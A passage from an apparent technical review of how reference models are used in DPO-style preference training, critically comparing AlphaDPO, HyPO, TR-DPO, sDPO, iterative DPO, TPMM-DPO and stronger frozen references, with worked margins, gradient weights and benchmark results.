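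After normalisation, the two parts of the loss have different scales. For two 200-token responses and the Llama-3 setting of β = 10, raising Δ_θ by 1 raises the policy's term by 10/200 = 0.05. If we treat the mean and standard deviation as constants, it also raises αM* by 0.2/s, where s is the standard deviation of Δ_θ − Δ_ref across pairs. For any s below 4, αM* rises more than the policy's term, and lowering the loss would push the policy towards the rejected response. Early in training the policy has barely moved, so s is close to zero. This may be why the run failed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral run had the same ratio of α to β and lost only 5 points.

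Some of AlphaDPO's overall gain over SimPO may come from noise or extra tuning. *RainbowPO* lists an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 points for each LC win rate on this benchmark, and differences between training runs add to that. AlphaDPO's gains of 3.1 and 2.1 points are larger than the listed uncertainty, but not by a wide margin. The listed hyperparameter searches for the two methods were the same size, with 24 combinations each, not counting the learning rate. But AlphaDPO's final γ values (0.15, 0.4 and 0.6) are not among the three in its listed search, so it evidently received some extra tuning.

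In the same study, AlphaDPO also beat SimPO by 1.5 to 2 points in four settings when neither used length normalisation. A gain in all four makes pure chance less likely, but it doesn't show that the SFT model contributes useful information about the pairs, because the reweighting can help without that information.

### Does AlphaDPO control the KL divergence?

Wu and colleagues also claim that the term M keeps the policy close to the reference. Their argument goes through TDPO, a version of DPO that works token by token. TDPO subtracts a further quantity δ from DPO's implicit reward difference:

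δ = β · SeqKL(y_l) − β · SeqKL(y_w).

SeqKL sums the KL divergence between the reference's and the policy's next-token distributions over every position in a response. Lemma 4.1 states that δ is approximately equal to M. The derivation replaces SeqKL(y) with log[π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)], the log-ratio for the tokens actually in the response.

The approximation is reasonable on average for text sampled from the reference, but training directly changes the probabilities of the responses in a preference dataset. Suppose the policy reached the worked pair's margin by raising the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and lowering the rejected one's by 5. The approximation then gives SeqKL(y_w) = −5, but a KL divergence cannot be negative.

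TDPO's own loss gives a simpler reason why the approximation δ ≈ M can't be accurate. The loss's argument is M − δ, because DPO's implicit reward difference is exactly M. If δ equaled M, the argument would be zero on every pair, and TDPO would learn nothing. But TDPO scored 52.8 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same paper, more than twice the model's score before training.

(The proof in the paper's appendix also reverses a sign twice. It first approximates SeqKL by log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which would make δ equal to −M, and then rewrites the result as +M. The errors cancel, and the version in the main text avoids both.)

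AlphaDPO scored 58.7 with M and 56.9 with TDPO's δ in its place, so the two quantities are not interchangeable in practice. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the reference's token-level probabilities. They also measured the KL divergence directly, which is better evidence about it than this comparison. As α increased, the divergence stayed about the same as SimPO's or fell slightly, and performance declined only modestly as the policy moved further from the reference. These results are compatible with a small reweighting of pairs and don't require a force pulling the policy back.

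### HyPO: ignoring the reference when it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues propose a much simpler rule, which they call Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. It replaces Δ_ref in the DPO loss with max(0, Δ_ref):

−log σ(β(Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref))).

HyPO leaves the reference margin unchanged if the reference ranks the pair correctly. On a pessimistic pair, it sets the margin to zero, the value it would have with a uniform reference. The change takes a few lines of code and has almost no effect on running time. Because σ is increasing, HyPO's gradient weight is the larger of the weights under DPO and under a uniform reference. The table compares the weights at Δ_θ = −10 and β = 0.1, without normalisation or γ.

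| Method | Δ_ref = −20 (the worked pair) | Δ_ref = +20 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Uniform reference | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AlphaDPO, α = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HyPO | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Like a uniform reference, HyPO prevents premature satisfaction. It also keeps a high target on pairs that the reference ranks correctly. This target matters less for the ranking, since the policy starts out ranking those pairs correctly, but it stops the policy from losing its existing margin.

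The rule does have a theoretical drawback, because no reference policy produces these margins. For any probability distribution, swapping the labels of two responses reverses the sign of the margin, but under HyPO the worked pair's reference margin changes from 0 to +20. The loss therefore no longer follows from the KL-penalised objective when annotators disagree.

If many annotators label a pair and split evenly, HyPO's loss is lowest at a policy margin of Δ_ref/2. For the worked pair this is −10, while DPO would keep the reference's −20. If 73% choose the preferred response, as a reward gap of 1 implies, the best margin is about +6.5 for HyPO, −10 for DPO and +10 for a uniform reference. HyPO thus reduces the influence of the SFT model but does not quite remove it, even on pessimistic pairs.

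### The matched test and what it leaves open

In the matched runs at β = 0.01 described earlier, Yuan and colleagues compared DPO with HyPO, using the SFT model as the reference for both. Each run trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A judge preferred HyPO's answers on 55.9% of AlpacaEval prompts and DPO's on the other 44.1%. With about 800 prompts, HyPO's win rate is more than three standard errors above 50%.

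| Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9% |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3% |
| HyPO with the SFT reference | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4% |

Even at the best of the five strengths tested, the likelihood term helped much less than clipping the reference margin. A general increase in the probability of good answers therefore doesn't fully explain HyPO's advantage.

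This is the cleanest evidence so far that negative reference margins do harm, because only one thing changes. DPO's score is the same as in the study's main comparison, so the shared settings were evidently also DPO's best among those tried. But the search covered only two values of β. HyPO increases the weight on every pessimistic pair, so at a fixed β the average weight is somewhat higher. If the reference margins were as spread out as those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average starting weight would rise by about 9%. Lowering β also weakens the effect of pessimistic margins, so DPO at a slightly lower β might have closed part of the gap.

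HyPO's headline results come from a stronger recipe that uses a model trained with SimPO as the reference and subtracts a constant h = 10, similar to SimPO's γ, from the difference in margins. The ablation on Llama-3-8B averages four numbers, the LC and raw win rates of the base and instruct versions.

| Version | Average change from full HyPO |
|---|---|
| Without the constant h | −1.5 |
| With the SFT reference instead of the SimPO-trained one | −4.1 |
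| Without either | −4.2 |
| Standard DPO | −8.9 |

Clipping alone thus accounts for about 4.7 of the 8.9 points between standard DPO and full HyPO, and the SimPO-trained reference accounts for most of the rest. For the base version, the LC win rate rises from 24.3 with DPO to 28.8 with clipping and 34.7 with full HyPO. SimPO scored 30.7 in the same study, so HyPO needed the stronger reference to overtake it. The ablation has no run of standard DPO with that reference, so we can't tell how much clipping still adds once the reference has improved, or whether the SimPO-trained model would have helped DPO just as much.

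Another experiment in the study gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. HyPO's implementation uses a smooth approximation to max(0, Δ_ref), and Yuan and colleagues tried three levels of smoothness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The smoothest version scored 48.3 and the others 49.5 and 49.6, which they attribute to a modest loss from smoothing. But the smoothest version differs from the exact maximum by at most log 2, or 0.69, on any pair. Even at β = 0.1, this changes the gradient weight by less than 0.02, so the difference of more than one point is probably due to chance. By this standard, the effect of clipping is convincing but the effect of h is doubtful. In *RainbowPO*, adding a constant margin to DPO lowered its scores, both with and without length normalisation.

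The full recipe also lowered mathematics scores in most settings. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.8% before preference training to 73.5% with DPO, 71.3% with SimPO and 70.3% with HyPO. For the SFT version of the base model, DPO raised the score from 50.3% to 54.7%, while HyPO lowered it slightly to 49.7%. HyPO did better on some other tests, especially ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, and had the highest average in three of four settings. The loss in mathematics may come from the weaker pull towards the SFT model or from the SimPO-trained reference.

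### When the reference is right and the label is wrong

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO amplifies label noise. The size of this effect depends on β. Suppose the SFT model rightly favours one response by 20 but the annotator chooses the other, so Δ_ref is −20. At β = 0.1, HyPO gives this wrong label a starting weight of 0.88. If the annotator had chosen correctly, Δ_ref would have been +20 and the starting weight 0.5, so the wrong label gets 1.8 times the weight of the right one. At β = 0.01, the weights are 0.55 and 0.5, a difference of only 10%.

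DPO would start both labels at 0.5. HyPO is therefore probably the better choice when labels are reliable and the reference's margins are mostly noise. But if the labels are doubtful and the reference can judge the answers to some extent, clipping its margins discards a useful sign that a label may be wrong.

AlphaDPO might handle this case better, since it reduces the weight on pairs that the policy is slow to learn. Neither study tests this by deliberately reversing some labels. Such a test would be easy to run and would show whether the two methods fail on different kinds of pair.

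### Constraints on the reference margin

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* offers another remedy for pessimistic pairs, constrained preference optimization. The paper abbreviates it to CPO, the same initials as contrastive preference optimization, which is a different method. The constrained version adds a condition to the RLHF objective so that the optimal policy prefers the response with the better label. In the loss, the condition appears as an additional term Ψ:

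−log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) − Ψ).

Subtracting Ψ has the same effect as raising the reference margin by Ψ/β. The aim is to keep the resulting target, Δ_ref + Ψ/β, nonnegative. For the worked pair, this requires a Ψ of at least 2. HyPO can be written in the same form, with Ψ = −βΔ_ref on pessimistic pairs and Ψ = 0 on all others. It therefore adds the smallest term that keeps each target nonnegative.

A constant Ψ, as in the method's simplest variant, is much less precise. To cover a pair with a reference margin of −47 at β = 0.1, Ψ would have to be 4.7. Every pair would then start with a weight of 0.99, including those that the reference already ranks correctly, and the weights would differ little between pairs until the policy had moved a long way. At β = 0.01, a constant of 0.47 is enough, and the starting weight is 0.62. The constraint is much less disruptive when β is small, but fewer pairs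 need it then.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds even without the constraint that the paper presents as a repair of it. The argument for a non-negative target therefore has to rest on premature satisfaction, and HyPO's matched test supports that argument.

### Mixing two references

The method in *RainbowPO* doesn't treat pessimistic pairs differently from others. It multiplies the SFT model's margin by a constant ρ between 0 and 1 and fills the rest with SimPO's target margin. With log-probabilities averaged per token, the argument of σ is

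β(a_w − a_l) − ρβ(a_w,ref − a_l,ref) − (1 − ρ)γ,

where a_w,ref and a_l,ref are the SFT model's averages. The result is length-normalised DPO at ρ = 1 and SimPO at ρ = 0. The paper derives the formula by mixing the SFT model with a hypothetical policy that favours the preferred response by the same amount in every pair. That policy is open to the same objection as a γ derived from a uniform distribution, but the loss works as a practical compromise all the same. In a version with summed log-probabilities and no γ, ρ = 0.5 would give the worked pair a weight of 0.5 and an optimal margin of 0, halfway between DPO and a uniform reference.

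Unlike AlphaDPO, the mixture keeps DPO's sign for the SFT margin. Its results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct depend on the rest of the loss and on the judge. Adding the mixture to plain DPO lowered the LC win rate by 1.7 points when GPT-4 judged the answers and raised it by 2.9 points when Llama-3-70B did. The average gain across both judges and both kinds of win rate was 0.04 points. When the loss also used length normalisation, the average gain was 1.59 points, mostly from GPT-4's judgements.

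The paper's full method also scales each pair by how predictable its responses are. Removing the mixture from that method lowered the LC win rate from 51.7 to 50.5 with GPT-4 as the judge, but raised it from 63.9 to 64.6 with Llama-3-70B. Because the direction of the effect depends on the judge, the mixture probably adds little when the other components are present. This is consistent with the small gain that Wu and colleagues found on the same model when they subtracted a fraction of the SFT margin.

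Both results also suggest adding length normalisation before trying to improve the reference. Removing it from *RainbowPO*'s full method hurt performance more than removing any other component.

### References that help to choose the label

In all these methods the label is given, and the reference affects only how strongly the pair counts. In self-rewarding training, the reference can also influence which response counts as preferred. A self-rewarding model writes several answers to a prompt, compares them, and trains on its own judgements. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting these judgements. The model can answer a written question about which response is better, or the developer can check which response has the higher implicit reward.

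In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral 7B, the two judgements disagreed on about half of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the model to make the two agree and apply DPO only to pairs where they do. The choice of reference can reverse the implicit reward's ranking. If the worked pair had no label, its first response would have the higher implicit reward under the SFT reference, because the policy has raised that response's relative probability by 10. Under a uniform reference, the second response would rank higher because the policy still assigns it a higher probability.

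Zhou and colleagues use an adaptive reference model to make the implicit reward more consistent. To measure its effect, they repeated the last of three training rounds without it. The length-controlled win rate fell from 24.9 to 23.6, and the raw win rate from 23.9 to 22.6. Removing any one of the method's four other components had a similar or somewhat larger effect. With one run per version, a difference of 1.3 points is weak evidence for the adaptive reference, especially since the model's own judgements also changed.

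## References updated from the policy during training

HyPO and AlphaDPO change how the loss uses the SFT model's margins but keep the SFT model frozen. Other methods replace the reference during training, usually with a recent copy of the policy. Their premise is that a frozen reference becomes outdated, because the penalty keeps measuring distance from the starting policy even after training has improved on it.

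### Why a frozen reference might go stale

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) propose updating the reference during training in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* to address a common problem with DPO. Training often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Since probabilities add up to 1, some of the lost probability goes to text outside the dataset, which no annotator has judged. They suspect that the shape of the loss makes this hard to undo. The gradient weight approaches zero as Δ_θ, the policy's log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected responses, rises above Δ_ref, the same margin under the reference. A model that starts out by lowering the probability of preferred responses may therefore never recover.

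Copying the policy into the reference resets Δ_θ − Δ_ref to zero and every gradient weight to 0.5. For the worked pair, the weight rises from 0.27 to 0.5, which counteracts premature satisfaction. But a pair with Δ_ref = +20 and Δ_θ = +30 gets the same increase, although the policy already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Unlike HyPO, which raises the weight only for pessimistic pairs, a reset raises it for every pair with Δ_θ > Δ_ref, including mislabelled ones.

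Resetting the reference changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. The new loss doesn't favour raising the preferred response's probability over lowering the rejected one's, so only experiments can show whether updating the reference keeps probability on good text.

Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested updating the reference on a toy problem with nine possible sequences, a tiny recurrent network and a single preference pair. Across 100 runs, DPO with a frozen reference moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. Updating the reference made those sequences less likely and the preferred sequence more likely. KTO with a frozen reference did not move probability outside the pair on the same problem, so this does not happen with every method that uses a frozen reference.

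### Soft and hard updates

The resulting method is TR-DPO, where TR stands for "trust region", a term from optimisation for the area around the current solution within which the next step must stay. It has two versions. The hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference every τ training steps. The soft update moves the reference part of the way at each step:

new reference parameters = α · policy parameters + (1 − α) · old reference parameters.

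Soft updates with α = 0 are ordinary DPO, and with α = 1 the reference would always equal the policy. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' measurements, soft updates added 4% to DPO's training time and hard updates added 3%. But a developer can't calculate Δ_ref for the whole dataset in advance, so the reference model has to stay in memory.

Taken literally, the soft update makes the reference follow the policy so closely that the reference has almost no effect. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps, or two thirds of a step at α = 0.6. Δ_θ − Δ_ref then stays close to zero, and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5 however much the policy has learned.

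The reported results don't fit this description well. On Llama-3-8B, soft updates with α = 0.1, which implies a lag of nine steps, gave an LC win rate of 17.2 on AlpacaEval 2. Copying the policy every 16 steps gives a similar average lag of about eight steps but scored 26.4. Perhaps the soft updates ran less often than once per step.

### In the ideal case, updating is a smaller β

Suppose that every round of training reaches its optimum and that the reward stays the same. Starting from the SFT model π_0, the first round ends at

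π_1(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If π_1 is the reference for the second round, the new optimum multiplies it by the same exponential, which gives π_0(y|x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β) up to a constant. After k rounds the exponent is kr(x, y)/β, and the policy's margin on a pair is

Δ_ref + k · (reward gap)/β,

where Δ_ref is still the SFT model's margin. A single run with the frozen SFT model and a coefficient of β/k has exactly the same optimum. If β varies between rounds, the values of 1/β add up.

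The table applies this to the worked pair and to the earlier example, where a garbled reply has a log-probability 100 lower than a fluent one under the SFT model. The last column gives the reward advantage at which the garbled reply becomes as likely as the fluent one.

| Rounds at β = 0.1 | Equivalent β in one run | Margin of the worked pair | Advantage the garbled reply needs |
|---|---|---|---|
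| 1 | 0.1 | −10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.033 | +10 | 3.3 |

The third round makes the preferred response the most likely. It also reduces protection against errors in the reward estimate to a third of its original level, because the loss no longer includes the SFT model directly. With unlimited rounds, the policy would put all of its probability on whichever response has the highest estimated reward.

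Reward errors add up across rounds, as the reward does. If the reward estimate in round i is off by e_i, the exponent after k rounds contains (e_1 + … + e_k)/β. An error that recurs in every round grows as fast as the reward, and a single run at β/k would amplify it just as much. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of k. In the ideal case, updating the reference therefore amplifies errors no more than lowering β does.

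Unlike in the ideal case, real training rounds can stop short of the optimum or overshoot it, and the two procedures take different paths. These differences could help or hurt. Suppose a pair's margin grows by the same amount in each of three rounds. The run at β reduces the pair's weight as much in the first round as the frozen run at β/3 does over all three. Updating the reference then resets the weight, and the reduction starts again. Any advantage of updating over using a smaller β has to come from such differences or from new data between rounds.

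### What TR-DPO achieved

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (Anthropic-HH) and on summaries of Reddit posts. They set β = 0.05 for both DPO and TR-DPO and used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' outputs on 500 test prompts per task. They chose α = 0.6 and τ = 512 with the smallest model and used the same values for the larger ones. Each cell gives the percentages of TR-DPO's wins and losses against DPO, and the rest are ties.

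| Model | Dialogue, soft | Dialogue, hard | Summaries, soft | Summaries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 42.4 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 36.8 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| 6.9B | 35.0 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 37.4 | 40.0 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| 12B | 40.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 34.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

TR-DPO led in eight of the twelve comparisons. With 500 prompts, the gap between wins and losses has a standard error of about four points, and only the gap in the first cell exceeds two standard errors. On the 2.8B model, TR-DPO led by an average of 5.8 points. On the two larger models, for which nobody had tuned α and τ, its average lead was 0.2 points.

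The results for hard updates on summaries are also difficult to interpret. With 73,396 training pairs, a batch size of 128 and a single epoch, a run lasts 573 steps, so at τ = 512 the reference changes only once, with 61 steps left. By then the learning rate has fallen to 13% of its peak, and the remaining steps account for less than 2% of the learning rate summed over the run. An update this late can hardly change the model, yet the gains highlighted in the paper's introduction come from this setting, with leads of 8.4 points for DPO, 14.3 for IPO and 15 for KTO, all on the 6.9B model. Sampling error doesn't explain leads of 14 or 15 points. Either the runs were longer than the listed settings imply, or the models being compared differed in some other way.

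The results on Llama-3-8B look much stronger. Gorbatovski and colleagues followed the set-up of Meng and colleagues, with α = 0.8 and τ = 32, which gave 14 reference updates per run on UltraFeedback.

| Reference | Base: LC win rate | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: LC win rate | Instruct: raw win rate | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (DPO) | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
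| Soft updates | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| Hard updates | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |

The instruct version's raw win rate rose by about nine points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only about three, so longer answers probably explain much of the raw gain. Its changes on Arena-Hard were within the benchmark's margin of error. The base version's length-controlled win rate rose by over nine points.

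Updating the reference instead of keeping it fixed did not visibly harm general ability. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the base version averaged 71.2 with DPO, compared with 71.1 and 71.3 with the two kinds of update.

The best settings vary widely. Of the soft updates tested on the base version of Llama-3, those with α = 0.8 worked best, but with the same α, Pythia 2.8B's summaries lost to DPO's on 75% of prompts and won on 19%. Copying the policy into the reference every 64 steps helped Llama-3 but made Pythia worse on both tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues also report that α = 0.9 and intervals below 16 steps made training unstable.

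### Would a smaller β do as well?

The Llama-3 comparison can't show whether updating the reference caused the nine-point gain, because the DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues' paper and not from new runs. Yuan and colleagues' DPO run, also from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, reached 24.3 on the same benchmark, so a different baseline could remove most of the gain. The sweep over τ avoids this problem because all of its runs come from one study. The LC win rate rose from 20.3 with one update (τ = 256) to 27.7 with 14 (τ = 32). More frequent updating changed the result, but in the ideal case it is equivalent to a smaller β. A sweep over β with a frozen reference would show whether the updates had any effect beyond that.

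Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO and TR-DPO across a range of β values, using Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data. For each β, they measured the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model and had GPT-4 rate the policy's answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. The two methods scored about the same at small divergences. As divergence grew, DPO's scores began to fall earlier, and TR-DPO's reached a higher peak. The researchers conclude that lowering β in DPO is not enough to match TR-DPO.

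The best evidence that updating does more than indirectly lower β comes from a comparison in which TR-DPO at β = 0.03 moved as far from the SFT model as DPO did at β = 0.01. The ideal case predicts this ratio for τ = 512, because two updates divide a dialogue run into three rounds, but the last round is too short for the match to mean much. At the same distance, TR-DPO gave both the preferred and the rejected responses higher probabilities and got better ratings. It had apparently lost less probability to text outside the dataset, as the stale-reference argument predicts.

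The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and 150 prompts, and Gorbatovski and colleagues had picked α and τ because those values rated well on the same task. The sweep varied only β, but a lower learning rate or earlier stopping can also keep DPO from going too far and might have produced the same improvement.

### Stepwise DPO: one dataset in several stages

In *sDPO* (short for stepwise DPO), Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) update the reference between datasets instead of within a run. They divide the preference data into parts and train on one at a time, using the model from each stage as both the starting point and the reference for the next. They order the parts from easy to hard, based on how often the initial model already ranks the pairs correctly.

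Kim and colleagues describe the reference margin as a lower bound that the policy learns to exceed. A better reference raises this bound, so the policy has to learn a larger margin in later stages. They trained an SFT version of the 10.7-billion-parameter model SOLAR first on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from a cleaned UltraFeedback. The first stage raised the average Δ_ref on UltraFeedback from −38.60 to −25.10, although the model had not yet trained on those pairs.

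The final model averaged 74.31 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 72.67 for DPO on all the data at once and 69.51 before preference training. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accounted for about two thirds of the gain over DPO. On MT-Bench, which grades written answers, the final model scored only slightly higher than DPO, 7.43 against 7.35.

An ablation suggests that updating the reference does not explain sDPO's gain over DPO. With the pairs divided at random, sDPO still updated its reference between stages but scored only 72.56, slightly below DPO. The gain therefore depended on the order of the data. A run that kept the order but froze the SFT model as the reference would show whether updating contributed anything. Kim and colleagues also compared sDPO with DPO at only one set of hyperparameters, so they didn't test a smaller β.

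Measurements by Kim and colleagues also show how far a real stage can be from its ideal optimum. After the second stage, the model's average margin on UltraFeedback was 84.35, an increase of 109. They took their settings from Zephyr, which used β = 0.1. At that value, the increase implies an average reward gap of 10.9, which means near-certainty about the labels. They see the increase as a probable sign of overfitting and warn against using such a model as a reference for the same data. Each pair has only one label, so no finite margin minimizes the loss, and another round on the same pairs would start from margins that are already far too large.

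### Iterative DPO and accumulating errors

Iterative DPO also uses each round's output as the next reference, but it collects new data between rounds. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a judge or reward model picks the preferred and rejected ones, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The reference is then the model that generated the pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues advise. With a frozen reference, the new pairs would come from a different model. Because the data changes along with the reference, any improvement over a single round may come mostly from the new responses.

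In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) warn that each round can also inherit mistakes from the previous one, because when a policy that has learned from wrong labels becomes the reference, its bias enters the next objective. They tested this over three rounds with Llama-3.2-3B on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. They labelled the pairs with a reward model, then reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the answers with the SFT model's. The last column shows results for their method, TPMM-DPO, and the other figures are for ordinary iterative DPO.

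| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Without added noise, iterative DPO improved in every round, so updating doesn't inevitably cause a decline. The last two rows are weak evidence about accumulating errors, because with half the labels reversed there is nothing to learn, and with 70% reversed, a method that learned the labels perfectly would get worse in each round. The rows for 10% and 30% are more informative. In both, the win rate fell by about two points in the third round, which is not much more than the sampling error for 1,000 prompts. The drop at 10% noise was clearer on UltraFeedback prompts, from 57.4 to 51.1.

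Something other than errors passed on through the reference could explain these drops. The experiment reversed a new random set of labels in each round, and independent errors should partly cancel. Fu and Xue kept β at 0.1 throughout, which in the ideal case is equivalent to β = 0.033 after three rounds. Less reliable labels require a stronger penalty, so the third round may have moved the policy further from the SFT model than the quality of the data justified. Raising β in later rounds, or training on the same new pairs with the SFT model as the reference, would help separate these explanations.

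### Merging earlier policies

TPMM-DPO (trajectory-aware preference-guided model merging) builds the reference by taking a weighted average of the parameters of several earlier policies. It holds those policies fixed and learns the averaging weights by minimising the reference-free DPO loss on the preference data, with an entropy bonus that keeps one model from receiving all the weight.

The merged reference slows the policy's movement away from the SFT model. If the average includes the SFT model, all weights are equal, and averaging the parameters also averages the margins, then the optimal margins of the worked pair over three rounds are −10, −5 and −1.7, compared with −10, 0 and +10 without merging. The three rounds are then equivalent to a single run at about β = 0.055. Part of the method's benefit could therefore come from a stronger penalty, and Fu and Xue report no run of iterative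 DPO with a larger β to rule this out.

At 10% noise, TPMM-DPO's win rate in the third round was 68.4 with learned weights and 63.7 with equal weights, so learning the weights seems to matter. However, the strength of the entropy bonus was chosen using the same win rates, and the other strengths tested gave between 63.0 and 67.1. rDPO, a rival method that corrects the loss for the expected share of wrong labels, reached 65.9. TPMM-DPO also led iterative DPO by 6.9 points without added noise, nearly as much as its 8.7-point lead at 10% noise, so its advantage can't come only from preventing label errors from accumulating.

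### Fixed and moving anchors

In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) compares fixed and moving references, which are called anchors in the paper. The method, Anchored Direct Preference Optimization, extends the DPO loss to uncertain labels and to groups of more than two responses. Moving anchors did 5% to 11% better than fixed ones in three of four noisy settings where the policy learned by exploring online.

In distillation, where one policy learned to imitate another from a fixed dataset, the better choice depended on the task. A fixed anchor gave the best result on HalfCheetah, while a moving one reached 73% of the teacher's performance on Hopper. Both tasks involve simulated robots with a handful of joints, so these small-scale results may not carry over to language models. Three settings out of four is also weak support for a general rule.

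Wang defines "standard DPO" with a uniform anchor, so ADPO's larger headline gains over it, of 12% to 93% under noise, come from comparing anchoring to a model with anchoring to none. The comparison favours having a reference when labels are unreliable, whether fixed or updated, but doesn't test whether updating it helps.

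## Does a better reference model give a better policy?

A reference copied from the policy during training is only as good as the policy was at that point. A developer could instead use a frozen reference that is better than the SFT model from the start. The best way to test whether this helps is to change the reference but keep the same starting model, because a better starting model would probably produce a better policy with any reference.

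### Stronger references for two 7B models

Liu and colleagues changed only the reference model, training the two SFT models from their β sweep, Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B, with each of two stronger references. On AlpacaEval 2, the references Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct have LC win rates of 20.55 and 34.40, compared with 7.57 and 8.50 for the SFT models. The table shows the best LC win rate for each combination over several values of β.

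| Reference | Mistral 7B | Best β | Tulu 2 7B | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 16.25 | 0.01 | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 1 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 0.01 | 11.17 | 1 |

Mistral 7B gained 4.0 points from the Mistral-Instruct reference, about two standard errors if the scores are independent. The advantage held at every β tested in both series: 19.58 against 14.03 at β = 0.1, 17.18 against 16.25 at 0.01, and 15.34 against 12.36 at 0.005. The much stronger Llama reference did slightly worse than the SFT model. For Tulu 2, the two strong references ranked in the opposite order. Llama added 0.7 points, well within the noise. With Mistral-Instruct, the policy scored lower than it had before DPO, and it degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less.

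Liu and colleagues conclude that a strong reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, which probably means a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral 7B and Mistral-Instruct come from the same base model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3. The reference and policy don't need the same tokenizer, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 tokenize text differently. This is consistent with the DPO loss, which uses only the log-probability of each whole response.

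The evidence for compatibility is thin. It rests on two starting models, and only one of the two supposedly compatible combinations clearly improved. Liu and colleagues call for better ways to measure similarity. They mention the KL divergence between the two models, but it is hard to estimate because there are so many possible responses. A simpler measurement would compare the reference's margins with the starting model's, which would take one pass over the dataset. Since the reference enters the loss only through its margins, Δ_ref, any incompatibility must appear in them.

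### Why a strong reference suits a larger β

Both improvements over the SFT reference occurred at β = 1, which is 50 to 100 times the best β with the SFT model as reference. This is because the optimal margin is Δ_ref + (reward gap)/β, so with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, it is only 1 above the reference's margin. Such a large β keeps the policy where it began if the reference is the starting model, but draws it towards a better model if that model is the reference.

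The reference can have a large effect on individual pairs. Suppose the policy starts with a margin of −20 on a pair and the reference has +10. At β = 1, the gradient weight stays close to 1 until the policy's margin approaches 10. If the policy instead starts at +10 and the reference has −20, the weight is near zero and the pair has almost no effect on training. The gradient never lowers a pair's margin, so the policy moves towards the reference only where the reference favours the preferred response more than the policy does.

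Imitation would also explain why Mistral 7B's best score, 20.25, is so close to the 20.55 of its reference, which has the same number of parameters. A developer with access to the reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, could use it directly or start DPO from it.

But imitating margins doesn't necessarily teach a model to write good answers. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the Llama reference closely resembles a model that scores 34.40, yet Mistral 7B scored 9.59 at that β, its lowest result with either strong reference. The loss compares the two models only on the responses in the dataset, and a 7B model can match a 70B model's margins on those responses without writing like it.

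Liu and colleagues also trained the SFT model with a stronger reference derived from it, the best DPO-trained version of Mistral 7B, which scored 16.24 in this comparison. The best new policy scored 16.75, again at β = 1, and the other four values of β gave scores between 14.80 and 15.20. The half-point gain over the reference is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Pre-DPO: train once, then start again

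*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) turns the same procedure into a method and tests it more widely. A developer first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO and freezes the result as the reference, called the guiding reference model. The developer then returns to the original SFT model and trains it with DPO on the same data, using that reference. Stepwise DPO and iterative DPO also use a trained model as the next reference, but they continue training that model instead of starting again from the SFT model.

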